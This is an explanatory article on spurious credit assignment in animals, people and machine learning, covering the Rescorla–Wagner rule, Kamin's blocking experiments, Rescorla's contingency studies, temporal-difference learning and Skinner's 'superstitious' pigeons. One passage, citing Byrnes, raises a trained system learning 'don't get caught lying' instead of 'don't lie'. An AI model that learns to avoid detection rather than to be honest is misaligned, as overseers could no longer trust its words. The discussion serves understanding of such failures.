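# Spurious credit assignment: how learners tie an outcome to the wrong cue

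## What it means to credit the wrong cue

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which features of a situation, or which earlier actions, brought about an outcome. Animals, people and machine-learning systems all have to solve it to learn from experience, and all sometimes get it wrong. Spurious credit assignment is the mistake of tying an outcome to something that merely accompanied it.

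Suppose a child puts a hand on a hot stove on a cloudy afternoon. The burn could teach the child to fear the stove. It could also teach a fear of the clouds in the window, of the kitchen, or of four o'clock. The burn here is the outcome, the event that the child is learning about. The stove, the clouds, the kitchen and the hour are cues, features of the situation that a learner can use to predict the outcome. Only the stove did any damage. The clouds are a spurious cue, one that accompanied the outcome in the learner's experience but did not cause it. The single event gives the child no way to tell them apart, because every one of these cues was there when the pain came. An adult would pick out the stove at once, but only because the adult already knows about stoves. (Some learners also lean towards certain cues from the start, as people seem to with pictures of snakes.)

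Theories of learning usually begin with the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome predicted. The child predicted no pain and felt a lot, so the error is large. Stolyarova (2018), in *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex*, reports broad agreement that the brain signals such errors by releasing dopamine. But from the size of the error, the learner can infer only that some prediction has to change. A learning rule must also determine which cue's prediction changes, and by how much.

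In this picture, the burn changes the child's value function, a learned estimate of the future reward (or pain) to expect from a situation or a plan. The value function shapes the policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions. "Keep away from stoves" and "stay in bed when it's cloudy" are both policies. If the child keeps seeing clouds without getting burned, the fear of clouds should fade, which psychologists call extinction.

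Some machine-learning systems are trained with a reward model, which can also credit the wrong cue. Developers first train this network on human judgements to score outputs, then use its scores as the reward when they train the system itself. If the reward model has credited the wrong feature of the outputs that people liked, the system will learn to produce that feature.

### Cues present together and cues spread over time

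The clouds and the stove were present at the same moment, so the child has to choose between them. The child had also climbed on a stool and ignored a warning, among other things, and one of those earlier actions may be to blame. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (González-Redondo, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) defines structural credit assignment as choosing among simultaneous candidates and temporal credit assignment as choosing among earlier events across a delay.

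The temporal problem is working out which earlier actions led to a reward. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* points out that a guest who says "great dinner!" doesn't tell the cook what to repeat, whereas one who praises the seasoning does. The problem is harder in the version of chess that *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes, because the player receives a reward of +1, −1 or 0 only at the end of the game, and the last move is very unlikely to be solely responsible for it.

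In practice the two problems occur together. Jocham and Brodersen (2016) point out that a learner outside the laboratory takes many actions, few of which matter. The consequences arrive late, with irrelevant actions in between, and many important outcomes have nothing to do with the learner's behaviour. A brain can bridge a short delay by keeping recently active connections open to change until the reward arrives. But Stolyarova explains that the reward signal then also strengthens the response to any irrelevant cue that appeared during the delay. González-Redondo's group simulated the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, and gave it the task of finding the one relevant stimulus among as many as eight distractors, with the reward delayed. The simulated network found it every time, though more slowly when there were more distractors.

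Some evidence suggests that crediting the cause of an outcome is a separate ability from crediting whatever came just before it. Stolyarova lists three rules a learner might follow: credit the choice that caused the reward, credit whatever choice came shortly before it, or credit choices made often in the run-up to rewards. She reports that people in Jocham's experiment credited causes and recent choices in parallel. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, could no longer connect a reward with the choice that earned it, and instead credited recent or frequent choices.

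In deep learning, "structural" credit assignment also often refers to assigning credit or blame to the individual parameters of a network. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets this sense aside to focus on credit assignment over time. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) names backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, as the typical algorithm for assigning credit to parameters. Backpropagation correctly computes how much each parameter contributed to the error, even when the network is relying on clouds. If clouds predicted the burns in the training data, the parameters that detect clouds will get the credit.

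The term "credit assignment" goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Minsky observed that a game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind the result. He thought that dividing the credit equally among them would work only if the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and that systems of that sort are weak at solving problems. His example of failure was a machine by Friedberg that generated short computer programs at random, ran them, and reinforced the individual instructions in those that worked. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. The machine was crediting single instructions for successes that depended on groups of instructions working together.

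### Coincidence, confounding and the wrong set of cues

A simple measure of how far a cue and an outcome go together is the contingency, which is the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without the cue:

ΔP = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

In the story, the true contingency between clouds and burns is zero, since burns are no more likely on cloudy days than on clear ones. The child has seen too few days, in which the two happened to coincide, and more experience would remove the coincidence. If half of all days are cloudy, the chance that five burns on five separate days all fall on cloudy ones is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. But a learner that tracks 64 irrelevant cues, each present on half of all days and independent of the rest, should expect two of them to match all five burns. A learner that tracks more cues therefore needs more days to rule out such coincidences.

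A learner's ability to tell the right cue from the wrong one depends on the number of separate occasions it learns from, which can be much smaller than the number of observations. The 2021 guide *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* retells an old legend in which the US military trained a classifier to recognise tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on days with different weather from the photographs without, and in the guide's version the classifier learned features such as the number of blue pixels in the sky. The story may never have happened, but if it did, a thousand more photographs from the same days would not have helped the classifier separate tanks from weather, while photographs from a few more days might have.

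In a different version of the stove story, the family lights it only in bad weather, to heat the house. Bad weather then brings both the clouds and the hot stove that causes the burns. The contingency between clouds and burns is now real, and it will still be there next winter. The weather is a confounder, a common cause of the cue and the outcome, which makes them correlate though neither causes the other. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, also distinguishes coincidental relationships from those confounded by an external variable.

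More data of the same kind does not correct this error. Ten years of watching clouds and burns will give the child a more precise estimate of a real correlation, and more confidence in the wrong cue. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that policy-gradient methods can credit a reward to every action that came before it, whether or not the action helped. The undeserved credit pushes the policy in different directions on different occasions, so with enough repetitions of the same situation it cancels out, leaving the actions that helped. This averaging removes credit given to coincidences, but it doesn't correct a confounded cue in a learner that only watches, because the undeserved credit then pushes in the same direction every time.

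The remaining error is combining the wrong set of cues. The University of Virginia's *The chapter epigraphs from Pudd'nhead Wilson's New Calendar* reproduces Mark Twain's example of a cat that sits on a hot stove-lid and afterwards avoids cold ones as well as hot ones. The cat has credited the stove, which is part of the cause, but left out the heat. A learner can also include one cue too many. A child who fears hot stoves only under cloudy skies will touch one in the sunshine. More data helps if it includes the case the learner is missing, which is a cold stove for the cat and a hot stove on a clear day for the child.

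The same ambiguity can arise in describing a punishment. Byrnes (2022), in *The technical alignment problem*, compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". If trainers can punish only the lies they discover, both descriptions fit every reward given and differ only on lies that nobody will discover. He also gives a plainer case, in which Tessa punches someone in the stomach. The victim mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, so learning that works as it should makes the victim flinch at Jessa afterwards.

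### Why good prediction is not knowledge of the cause

The barometer is philosophers' standard example of confounding. Low atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings the storm, but the reading has no effect on the storm. Suppose storms follow 8 in 10 low-pressure days and 1 in 10 other days, and the barometer is always accurate. The contingency, which is the probability of a storm after a low reading minus the probability after any other reading, is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This makes the reading an excellent predictor of storms.

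If someone disconnects the needle and sets it each morning by tossing a coin, the chance of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 whatever the needle reads, so the contingency drops to zero. Deliberately setting a cue to see whether the outcome changes is an intervention. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) builds an account of causation on interventions, in which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

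Woodward requires that a manipulation change the outcome, if at all, only by changing the cue. A person who moved the needle by changing the air pressure would also change the weather, and so would not learn whether the needle affects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds subtler failures. An experimenter who checks the pressure before choosing where to set the dial restores the old correlation. The coin toss avoids this mistake because it is unrelated to the pressure. In another case, patients given a useless drug may recover because receiving it from a doctor made them expect to.

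Sometimes observation without intervention cannot identify the cause, even in principle. Woodward compares two arrangements of three variables. In the first, Y causes both X and Z. In the second, X causes Y and Y causes Z. Both predict that all three variables will correlate and that X and Z will become independent once Y is held fixed, so no amount of observing these correlations can distinguish the two. Intervening to change Y can, because X and Z both change in the first arrangement, but only Z changes in the second.

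In other cases, a better record is enough to tell the cues apart. *Problems with learning values from observation*, a forum post, describes a fictional brain chemical, Utopamine, that alone determines happiness and also makes people smile when it exceeds 3 parts per million. The post argues that an AI system that learned what people value by watching them would credit the smiling. But the system in this example can also measure Utopamine. A commenter points out that if smiling and happiness also vary slightly for independent reasons, they will be unrelated among people with the same Utopamine level. In the philosopher Papineau's general definition, a quantity W "screens off" the correlation between X and Y when P(X & Y) differs from P(X)P(Y), but P(X & Y | W) = P(X | W)P(Y | W).

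The reply seems right, and it narrows the post's worry to learners that cannot see the confounder or fail to control for it. But controlling for the confounder requires it to vary independently of the cue. If a barometer never errs, no low-pressure day has a high reading, so the learner has nothing to compare. People control for confounders only in part. In *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, participants who learned about two possible causes could allow for one while judging the other, but only imperfectly, over both short and long periods.

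### When the difference matters

A barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it predicts one, which is all someone needs to decide whether to carry an umbrella. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) makes this point with the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the paper notes that the correlation probably reflects a stable natural pattern and could still be useful.

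Crediting the wrong cue starts to matter when the learner acts on the cue to change the outcome. Holding a barometer's needle at "fair", for example, will not prevent rain. Animals do act on predictive cues in this way. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, Polack, McConnell and Miller (2012) gave rats a means of producing a harmless sound, then paired that sound with something unpleasant. The rats afterwards avoided producing the sound, which the experimenters took as an attempt to control the outcome through its potential cause. Avoiding such a sound protects the rat if the sound causes the unpleasant event, but not if something else causes both.

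Crediting the wrong cue also matters when conditions change, because a confounded cue predicts the outcome only while the arrangement behind it lasts. If the family buys an electric heater, the clouds immediately stop predicting burns, but a child who had credited the stove has nothing to relearn. Google DeepMind (2022) described an artificial agent that relied on a confounded cue. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could watch a red expert do so. Following the red figure meant visiting the spheres correctly, and the agent performed well. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as competently, even though it could observe the negative reward it was collecting.

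## How credit is divided among cues that appear together

When a child gets burned with both the stove and the clouds in view, there is one prediction error and two cues to adjust. The best-known account of the adjustment is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for animals learning that a signal comes before food or a shock. Each cue has a number V, the strength with which it predicts the outcome. The learner adds up V for all the cues present, compares the total with what happens, and changes each of those cues by

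ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where α is the cue's learning rate, λ is the size of the outcome (1 for a burn, 0 for no burn) and ΣV is the total prediction. Navarro, in *RW1972*, splits the learning rate into two factors, one for the cue and one for the outcome, but a single rate is enough for the examples here.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and all the cues present share it. Earlier theories gave each cue its own error, so the stove, the clouds and the kitchen could each come to predict the whole burn. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops for all of them once their combined prediction matches the outcome, so credit that goes to one cue is no longer available to the others. Psychologists have used the rule well beyond animal learning, for example to explain how people judge correlations. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) concluded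 that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential.

Suppose the stove and the clouds both start at 0 and have a learning rate of 0.3. At the first burn the total prediction is 0 and the error is 1, so each cue rises to 0.30. At the second burn the total is 0.60 and the error is 0.40, so each cue gains 0.12 and reaches 0.42. The third burn raises each to 0.47, and with further burns both approach 0.5, where the error is zero. By then the child correctly expects a burn when both cues are present, but also mistakenly half expects one from the clouds alone.

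Cloudy days without the stove correct this. On the first one, the clouds predict 0.5 and nothing happens, so the error is −0.5 and the clouds' value falls to 0.35. A second such day lowers it to about 0.25. The stove's value stays at 0.5 because the rule changes only the cues that are present. Burns on sunny days raise the stove's value from 0.5 to 0.65 and then to about 0.76. With enough days of all these kinds, the clouds settle at 0 and the stove at 1. A cue that ended before the outcome arrived needs some lingering record, such as an eligibility trace, to receive any credit.

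Burns on sunny days also help to lower the clouds' value, but indirectly. Suppose a run of them has raised the stove's value to 1 while the clouds' value is still 0.5. At the next burn under a cloudy sky, the total prediction is 1.5, so the error is −0.5 even though the child has just been burned. Both values fall by 0.15, and later burns on sunny days restore the stove's value but not the clouds'.

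### When the cues never come apart

If the child encounters the stove and the clouds only together, the data don't determine how to divide the credit. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 predict every burn, and so do 0.9 and 0.1, or 0 and 1. Any split that sums to 1 leaves no error, so the rule stops changing the values at the first such split it reaches. That split depends on the starting values and the learning rates. If all the cues start at zero, each cue's final share is proportional to its learning rate.

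Suppose the sky is dramatic and the stove is dull, so the clouds have a learning rate of 0.4 and the stove 0.1. The first burn raises their values to 0.4 and 0.1, the second raises them to 0.6 and 0.15, and they end at 0.8 and 0.2. The child will be very afraid of a cloudy day but nearly indifferent to a hot stove in sunshine. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Pavlov reported it in dogs, which failed to respond to a weak signal they had only met together with a strong one.

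Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, reproduced the effect in rats. He first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, then interrupted them with three-minute signals, each ending in a half-second shock. A rat that fears the signal stops pressing. He measured this with the suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing.

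Rats received eight shocks, each signalled by a light and a faint 50-decibel noise together. The median ratio was then 0.03 for rats tested with the light and 0.42 for those tested with the noise. Rats could learn about the faint noise when it came alone, but more slowly. With an 80-decibel noise and sixteen shocks, the ratios were 0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise, so the rats had learned something about both cues.

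The overshadowing disappeared when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps. Rats then stopped pressing almost completely when either the light or the faint noise came on. He concluded that the light normally overshadows the faint noise because rats learn about the light much faster, and that a strong shock makes them learn about both cues so fast that neither gets a head start. A simpler explanation, under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is that a stronger shock means a larger λ, so there is more credit to divide and even a small share may be enough to stop a rat from pressing. The suppression ratio can't distinguish these explanations because it can't fall below zero, however frightened the rat is.

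### Blocking: the cue that was there first

The cues' starting values affect how credit is divided as much as their learning rates do. If one cue already fully predicts the outcome when a second cue is added, no prediction error remains to drive learning about the second. Kamin tested this by training some rats with the noise alone before adding the light, then testing all the rats with the light.

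| Training, with the number of shocks | Median suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together (8) | 0.05 |
| Noise alone (16), then light and noise together (8) | 0.45 |
| Light and noise together (8), then noise alone (16) | 0.25 |
| Noise alone (24) | 0.44 |

After eight trials in which a noise and a light together preceded a shock, naive rats stopped pressing a lever when the light came on. Rats already trained with the noise learned so little about the light from the same eight trials that they reacted to it much like rats that had never seen it. Kamin called this effect blocking. Rats that had the noise training after the joint trials fell in between, which he attributed to the four extra days between their last joint trial and the test. Blocking also appeared with one-minute signals, with a 3-milliamp shock, and when the first signal was a background noise switching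 off.

Kamin also swapped the roles of light and noise, and the first cue again blocked the second. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't distinguish causes from other cues, so a spurious cue can block a true one. Suppose a screen hides the stove during the child's first winter, and sparks fly over it on cloudy days. The child sees only the clouds, so their value climbs to 1. After the screen is removed, the child sees both the stove and the clouds at each burn. Because the clouds already predict the burn, the error is 0 and the stove gets no credit, however many such burns follow. To correct this, the child needs a burn on a sunny day, which would raise the stove's value from 0 to 0.3, or a cloudy day with a cold stove, which would lower the clouds' value from 1 to 0.7.

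The rats in Kamin's experiments noticed the added cue. He counted 153 rats that had sixteen noise trials and then a joint trial. On the first joint trial, before the shock arrived, their median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so they pressed a little more than they had for the noise alone. The ratio rose from the previous trial in 106 of these rats and fell in only 17.

A more sensitive test showed that blocked rats also learned a little about the light from the first joint trial. Kamin gave them four trials with the light alone and measured how fast they came to fear it. Their median ratio over those trials was 0.28, against 0.38 for rats that had previously heard only the noise. But rats given a single joint trial also had a ratio of 0.28, so the seven further joint trials had no detectable effect. Kamin proposed that an outcome produces learning only when it surprises the animal. In his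 account, the light's arrival made the first joint shock slightly surprising, but the rats expected the later ones.

If learning depends on surprise, a change in the outcome should restore it. Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light to the noise, and the ratio for the light fell to 0.14. Rats that had 4-milliamp shocks from the beginning still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the increase mattered more than the strength itself. The rule also predicts that the increase will restore learning. If the noise has an associative strength of 1 and the outcome rises to 2, the light and the noise share the new error of 1.

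Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two kinds of explanation for blocking. In the first, which includes Kamin's, an outcome that the animal already expects no longer produces learning. In the second, the animal stops learning about a cue it has found to be redundant. If the second were right, a learner that had blocked the true cause would go on ignoring it even after the spurious cue had stopped predicting the outcome. Kamin's results give some evidence against such a lasting effect. Rats given eight joint trials had far more opportunity to find the light redundant than rats given one, yet they later learned about it at the same speed. Experimenters have also found blocking after a single joint trial, before which the animals had no chance to discover that the added cue was redundant.

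Blocking is harder to reproduce than its place in textbooks suggests. In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported fifteen experiments using established procedures, none of which found a significant effect. They argued that selective publication may have made blocking look more reliable than it is. Soto replied in 2018 that existing theories predict these failures, given the kinds of stimuli used. It seems safest to assume that introducing a second cue late leads to blocking only under some conditions.

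### The background is a cue too

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, asked whether animals learn from the number of times a cue and an outcome occur together or from the contingency between them. In his first experiment, he divided 24 rats into three groups and played every group twelve two-minute tones in a two-hour session each day for five days.

One group received twelve shocks per session at random times, whether or not the tone was on. The tones filled a fifth of the session, so about 2.4 of these shocks fell during a tone. A second group had the same schedule without the shocks that fell outside the tones. A third received about 2.4 shocks per session at random times. Rescorla then played the tone while the rats were pressing a bar for food. Only the second group slowed its pressing sharply. The first group showed almost no fear of the tone,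 though it had received just as many shocks during the tone as the second.

The second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups, with different probabilities of shock per two-minute interval. When the probability was the same with and without the tone (0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0), the tone had little or no effect. When the probability during the tone was 0.4, each increase in the probability outside it, from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, weakened the rats' fear of the tone. Rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and 0 outside it feared the tone far more than rats with 0.4 in both conditions, even though the second group had received about four times as many shocks during the tone.

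Rescorla suggested that shocks without the tone either make the tone a safety signal, which cancels the fear, or draw the rat's attention to other things. The textbook chapter *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* recounts that he later stopped treating contingency as something the animal responds to directly, and replaced that account with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The rule doesn't include contingency, but it can produce the same results if the conditioning chamber counts as a cue.

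The chamber is present all the time, so it is the only cue when the tone is off. If each two-minute interval counts as one trial, then in the group with shock probabilities of 0.4 during the tone and 0.1 outside it, the chamber's value settles around 0.1. When the tone is on, the two values together must average 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for the tone. This exactly matches the contingency, 0.4 − 0.1, only if the learning rates are the same for intervals with and without a shock. In the group with a shock probability of 0.4 in both conditions, the chamber's value settles around 0.4 and leaves 0 for the tone, so the chamber blocks the tone even though no experimenter trained the chamber first.

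Weather is a background of the same kind. Cloudy weather usually lasts for hours before and after a burn, and each of those hours is a trial in which clouds were present but no burn followed. A learner that counts these trials will fairly quickly take credit away from the clouds. A learner that stores only the memorable moments will not, because the clouds and the burn always appear together in its record.

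A background can also take credit from a true cause. Suppose kettles and candles burn the child on 4 in 10 visits to the kitchen when the stove is cold, and a lit stove burns the child every time. The kitchen's share of the credit settles at 0.4 and the stove's at 0.6, so the child fears the stove less than if nothing else in the kitchen caused burns, though the stove is just as dangerous. If the sky was also overcast on every visit, the clouds and the kitchen always appeared together, and the 0.4 can be divided between them in any way.

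### Does the competition happen during learning or at the test?

According to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a rat learns almost nothing about a blocked light. The psychologist Ralph Miller proposed instead that the rat learns about the light but doesn't show it. In his comparator hypothesis, animals link each cue and the background to the outcome simply because they occur together with it. The cues compete later, at the test, when the animal responds to a cue only if that cue's link to the outcome is stronger than the link of whatever accompanied it in training.

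The two views differ on what should happen if the experimenter weakens the rival cue after training. Suppose a rat has gone through the blocking procedure and then hears the noise repeatedly without a shock. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this can't change the rat's fear of the light, because the light is absent. Under the comparator hypothesis, the light now has a weaker rival, so fear of it should appear. Kamin tried this and found that the block remained. But in 1999, Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported that responding to the blocked cue recovered, while Holland reported that it did not.

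Recovery would not have ruled out competition during learning either. In 1994 Van Hamme and Wasserman had revised the Rescorla–Wagner rule by giving a negative learning rate to an absent cue that the learner expects because its partner is present. When the noise is then presented without a shock, the absent light gains credit. The revised rule therefore also predicts recovery, even though cues still compete during learning.

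Madarasz, LeDoux and Johansen (2015), in *Evaluating contingencies by a dual system of learning*, used shocks without a signal to test both views. Some rats received only three tone–shock pairings. Others also received twelve shocks without the tone, either after the pairings or mixed in with them. A day later, the experimenters measured how long the rats froze in the original chamber and, separately, when the tone played in a different one.

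The additional shocks reduced fear of the tone whether they were mixed in or came afterwards. The ordinary Rescorla–Wagner rule has trouble explaining the effect of the later shocks, because the chamber can't block learning about the tone that is already over. The comparator hypothesis could explain the effect if the twelve shocks had made the rats more afraid of the chamber, but when the shocks came afterwards, fear of the tone fell without a corresponding change in fear of the chamber. In a second experiment, the team injected the rats' hippocampus with a drug that impairs learning about places. The rats froze less in the chamber, as expected, but the additional shocks still reduced their fear of the tone.

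Madarasz and his co-authors argue for a third view, in which the animal compares whole hypotheses about what predicts what. In one hypothesis only the chamber predicts shocks, in another only the tone does, and in others both do. Fear of the tone depends on the probability that the tone has any link to the shock. Their model had an average squared error of 13.4 on the rats' freezing scores, compared with 28.3 for a mathematical version of the comparator hypothesis and 67.1 for Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule, although both had more adjustable numbers.

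But the new model failed on a later experiment. When the twelve shocks came the next day, fear of the tone did not fall. The ordinary Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this, because the tone was absent. To fit the result, the team had to assume that rats compare hypotheses in the first session and afterwards only adjust the strengths of the links. So none of the accounts explains all of the data without such an addition. *Continuous time Bayesian causal structure learning* (Vastola, 2025) offers another model in which animals infer causes, one that also considers the order of events and how close together they occur.

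The disagreement affects how to find out which cue a learner has credited. If cues compete during learning, a child who shows no fear of clouds has given them no credit. If the competition happens at the test, the child may still have credited clouds, and could start to show fear of them after losing the fear of stoves.

### How many coincidences to expect

All of these examples have two or three cues, but a real afternoon has thousands of features. Suppose a learner tracks 1,000 features that have nothing to do with the outcome, each present or absent on any occasion as if by the toss of a fair coin. After ten episodes, some with the outcome and some without, the chance that a given feature was present exactly when the outcome occurred is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand matches all ten times is

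1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

A learner that looks for a perfect predictor has about a 62% chance of finding one that matches the outcome only by chance. If it also accepts features that were absent exactly when the outcome occurred, the chance rises to about 86%. If it also treats "exactly one of these two features was present" as a cue, it has another 499,500 candidates, and on average about 488 of them will match perfectly by chance.

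Each additional episode halves the expected number of matches. After twenty episodes, the chance of even one match among the original thousand features is about 1 in 1,000. A learner that doubles the number of features it tracks needs only one more episode to compensate. This holds only if the episodes are independent, and photographs taken on the same day, as in the tank legend, are not.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule handles this situation badly because it doesn't single out a perfect predictor. Suppose the true cause is added to the thousand irrelevant features, every value starts at zero with the same small learning rate, and the outcome occurs in five of the ten episodes. The rule settles on values that reproduce all ten episodes, but it spreads the credit over hundreds of features, leaving the true cause with a value of about 0.01. On a new day without the cause, the irrelevant features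 alone produce a prediction of around 0.45, and that prediction varies from day to day by much more than the cause would add. Any irrelevant feature that happened to match the outcome in all ten episodes has the same value as the true cause, since the two have identical histories.

A learner that assumed the outcome had one cause would do much better with the same ten episodes. It could discard every feature that had mispredicted the outcome even once, leaving the true cause and, on average, about one other feature that matched by chance. Madarasz and colleagues argue similarly for comparing hypotheses, some of which leave out most of the possible links. A learner that assumes everything might matter has to estimate the strengths of a very large number of links from a few observations, so it tends to fit coincidences. But assuming a single cause fails when the outcome depends on several things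 at once.

### Two chains of events at once

Outcomes can appear together, just as cues can. Suppose a lit stove warms the kitchen on the same afternoon that clouds bring rain. A learner that sees both cues followed by both outcomes could link each cue to each outcome. Two of those links would be correct, but the links from stove to rain and from clouds to warmth would be spurious. In *Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation*, Prentis and Bakkour simulated what happens to a learner that keeps forming spurious links like these.

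In their model, each feature has its own list of predictions about which features will follow it, at the next step and further ahead. The simulated agents had to choose starting features that would lead to a given result, and earned a reward for each feature of the result that they got right. Some agents faced one chain of events at a time, and others faced two chains running side by side. The chains were one to four steps long, and the researchers ran 250 agents in each condition.

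With one chain at a time, the agents eventually did equally well whatever the chain's length. With two chains, they did worse, and increasingly so as the chains got longer. Every step had two true links and two spurious ones, so the proportion of spurious links was the same in longer chains, but the errors accumulated. A true link always leads from a given feature to the same next feature, whereas a spurious link leads to whatever the other chain happens to contain that time. Those features have spurious links of their own, so errors spread to more features with each step, and predictions made from the start of a long chain contain the most errors. When Prentis and Bakkour made the agents ignore all the spurious links, performance returned to about the single-chain level.

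The mistakes were hard to see in familiar situations. The agents learned similar predictions for features that had often appeared together, as if they were a single feature. The agents did well on combinations they had met often, and worse on new combinations of the same features.

It is less certain that people learn this way. When Prentis and Bakkour gave 100 people a one-step version of the task, the feature-by-feature model described 46 of them better than the alternatives. Another 30 were best described by models that treat each combination of features as a unit, and the remaining 24 by random guessing. The researchers then ran the models fitted to those 46 people in harder worlds, where four chains unfolded together. Even after 1,080 practice trials, the models that discounted spurious links only a little performed poorly on combinations that had already appeared in practice.

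## How credit is spread over time

The Rescorla–Wagner rule changes the associative strengths of only the cues that are present when the outcome arrives. But by the time the child touches the stove, the climb onto the stool and the ignored warning are both over. To credit those earlier events, a learner needs a way to carry the prediction error back to them.

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, does this through the learner's own predictions. The learner keeps a value V for each situation. Whenever it moves from one situation, s, to the next, s′, it computes the error

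δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and changes V(s) by αδ. Here r is the reward received on the way, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because entering a situation with a better or worse prediction already produces an error.

Suppose the child always goes from the doorway to the stool to the stove, and then gets burned. Let V stand for expected pain, with 1 for a burn, α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first afternoon only the stove's value changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second, moving from the stool to the stove raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, so the stool's value becomes 0.25, and the burn then raises the stove's value to 0.75. The doorway gets its first credit, 0.125, on the third afternoon. Credit moves back one step per burn, so a cause ten steps before the burn gets no credit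 until the tenth burn.

Eligibility traces make this faster. A trace is a number attached to each situation or action. It rises by 1 when the situation or action occurs, then shrinks by a constant factor d at every step. The learner applies each new error to everything that still has a trace, in proportion to the trace:

change in V(s) = α · δ · dᵏ, where k is the number of steps since s

One burn can now change the value of the doorway, the stool and the stove at once. But the weights depend only on how long ago each cue appeared. With d = 0.9, the true cause ten steps back gets a weight of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while an irrelevant cue one step back gets 0.9.

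Repetition corrects this error only if the bystander is often absent. If a learner simply added up the weights, a bystander that appeared one step before the burn on more than 39% of occasions would get more credit than a cause that was present every time. A slower decay narrows the gap between their weights, but it also gives more credit to bystanders from further back. With d = 0.99, the cause gets a weight of 0.90, but everything in the last hundred steps gets more than 0.36.

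### Pigeons fed by the clock

If closeness in time is enough to earn credit, an animal that receives food regardless of what it does should credit whatever it was doing when the food arrived. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described such an experiment in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight, and a clock swung a food hopper into the cage for five seconds at a time, every 15 seconds. Six developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

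Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. A bird happened to be turning when the food came, so it turned more often, which made it more likely to be turning when the food came again. The birds typically repeated their rituals five or six times in 15 seconds, so they had often just performed one when the hopper appeared. Intervals of a minute between feedings were much less effective, but he could lengthen the interval once a ritual had taken hold. One bird fed once a minute began hopping from side to side. When Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped.

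Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food whatever they did, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. An observer pressed a button for each kind of behaviour. After dozens of daily sessions, every bird's behaviour had settled into two parts.

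Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped or paced along the wall. These activities differed from bird to bird and rarely coincided with food, so accidental rewards can't easily explain them. Later in the interval, and until the food came, the birds behaved much more alike. On the 12-second schedule, all four ended up pecking at the wall around the food opening. If the birds had credited the food to whatever they happened to be doing, their behaviour just before it came should have varied the most.

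One bird's behavior is particularly hard to explain with Skinner's account. On the irregular schedule, it had its head in the food opening when food arrived, so the food repeatedly rewarded that response. When it moved to the 12-second schedule, it began pecking just before the food arrived and put its head in the opening only earlier in the interval. For some of the birds, Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a key, and the general pattern hardly changed.

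They propose instead that pigeons peck when they expect food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated. They cite a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the upcoming food, so food earned by pecking can't explain why they continued. In later experiments with a food hopper in the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled instead of facing the wall. Circling resembles foraging on the ground.

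Skinner didn't accept the correction. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* quotes him as "quite sure" of his original observation, which he often repeated as a lecture demonstration. He may well have seen different rituals in different birds, especially if he watched them earlier in training. Steele (2019) notes that many details of his method are missing, which makes this hard to check. But Staddon and Simmelhag's birds also differed in the activities that food rarely followed, so different rituals don't establish that the birds credited them with producing the food. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for spurious credit than its name suggests.

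### How people credit delayed pain

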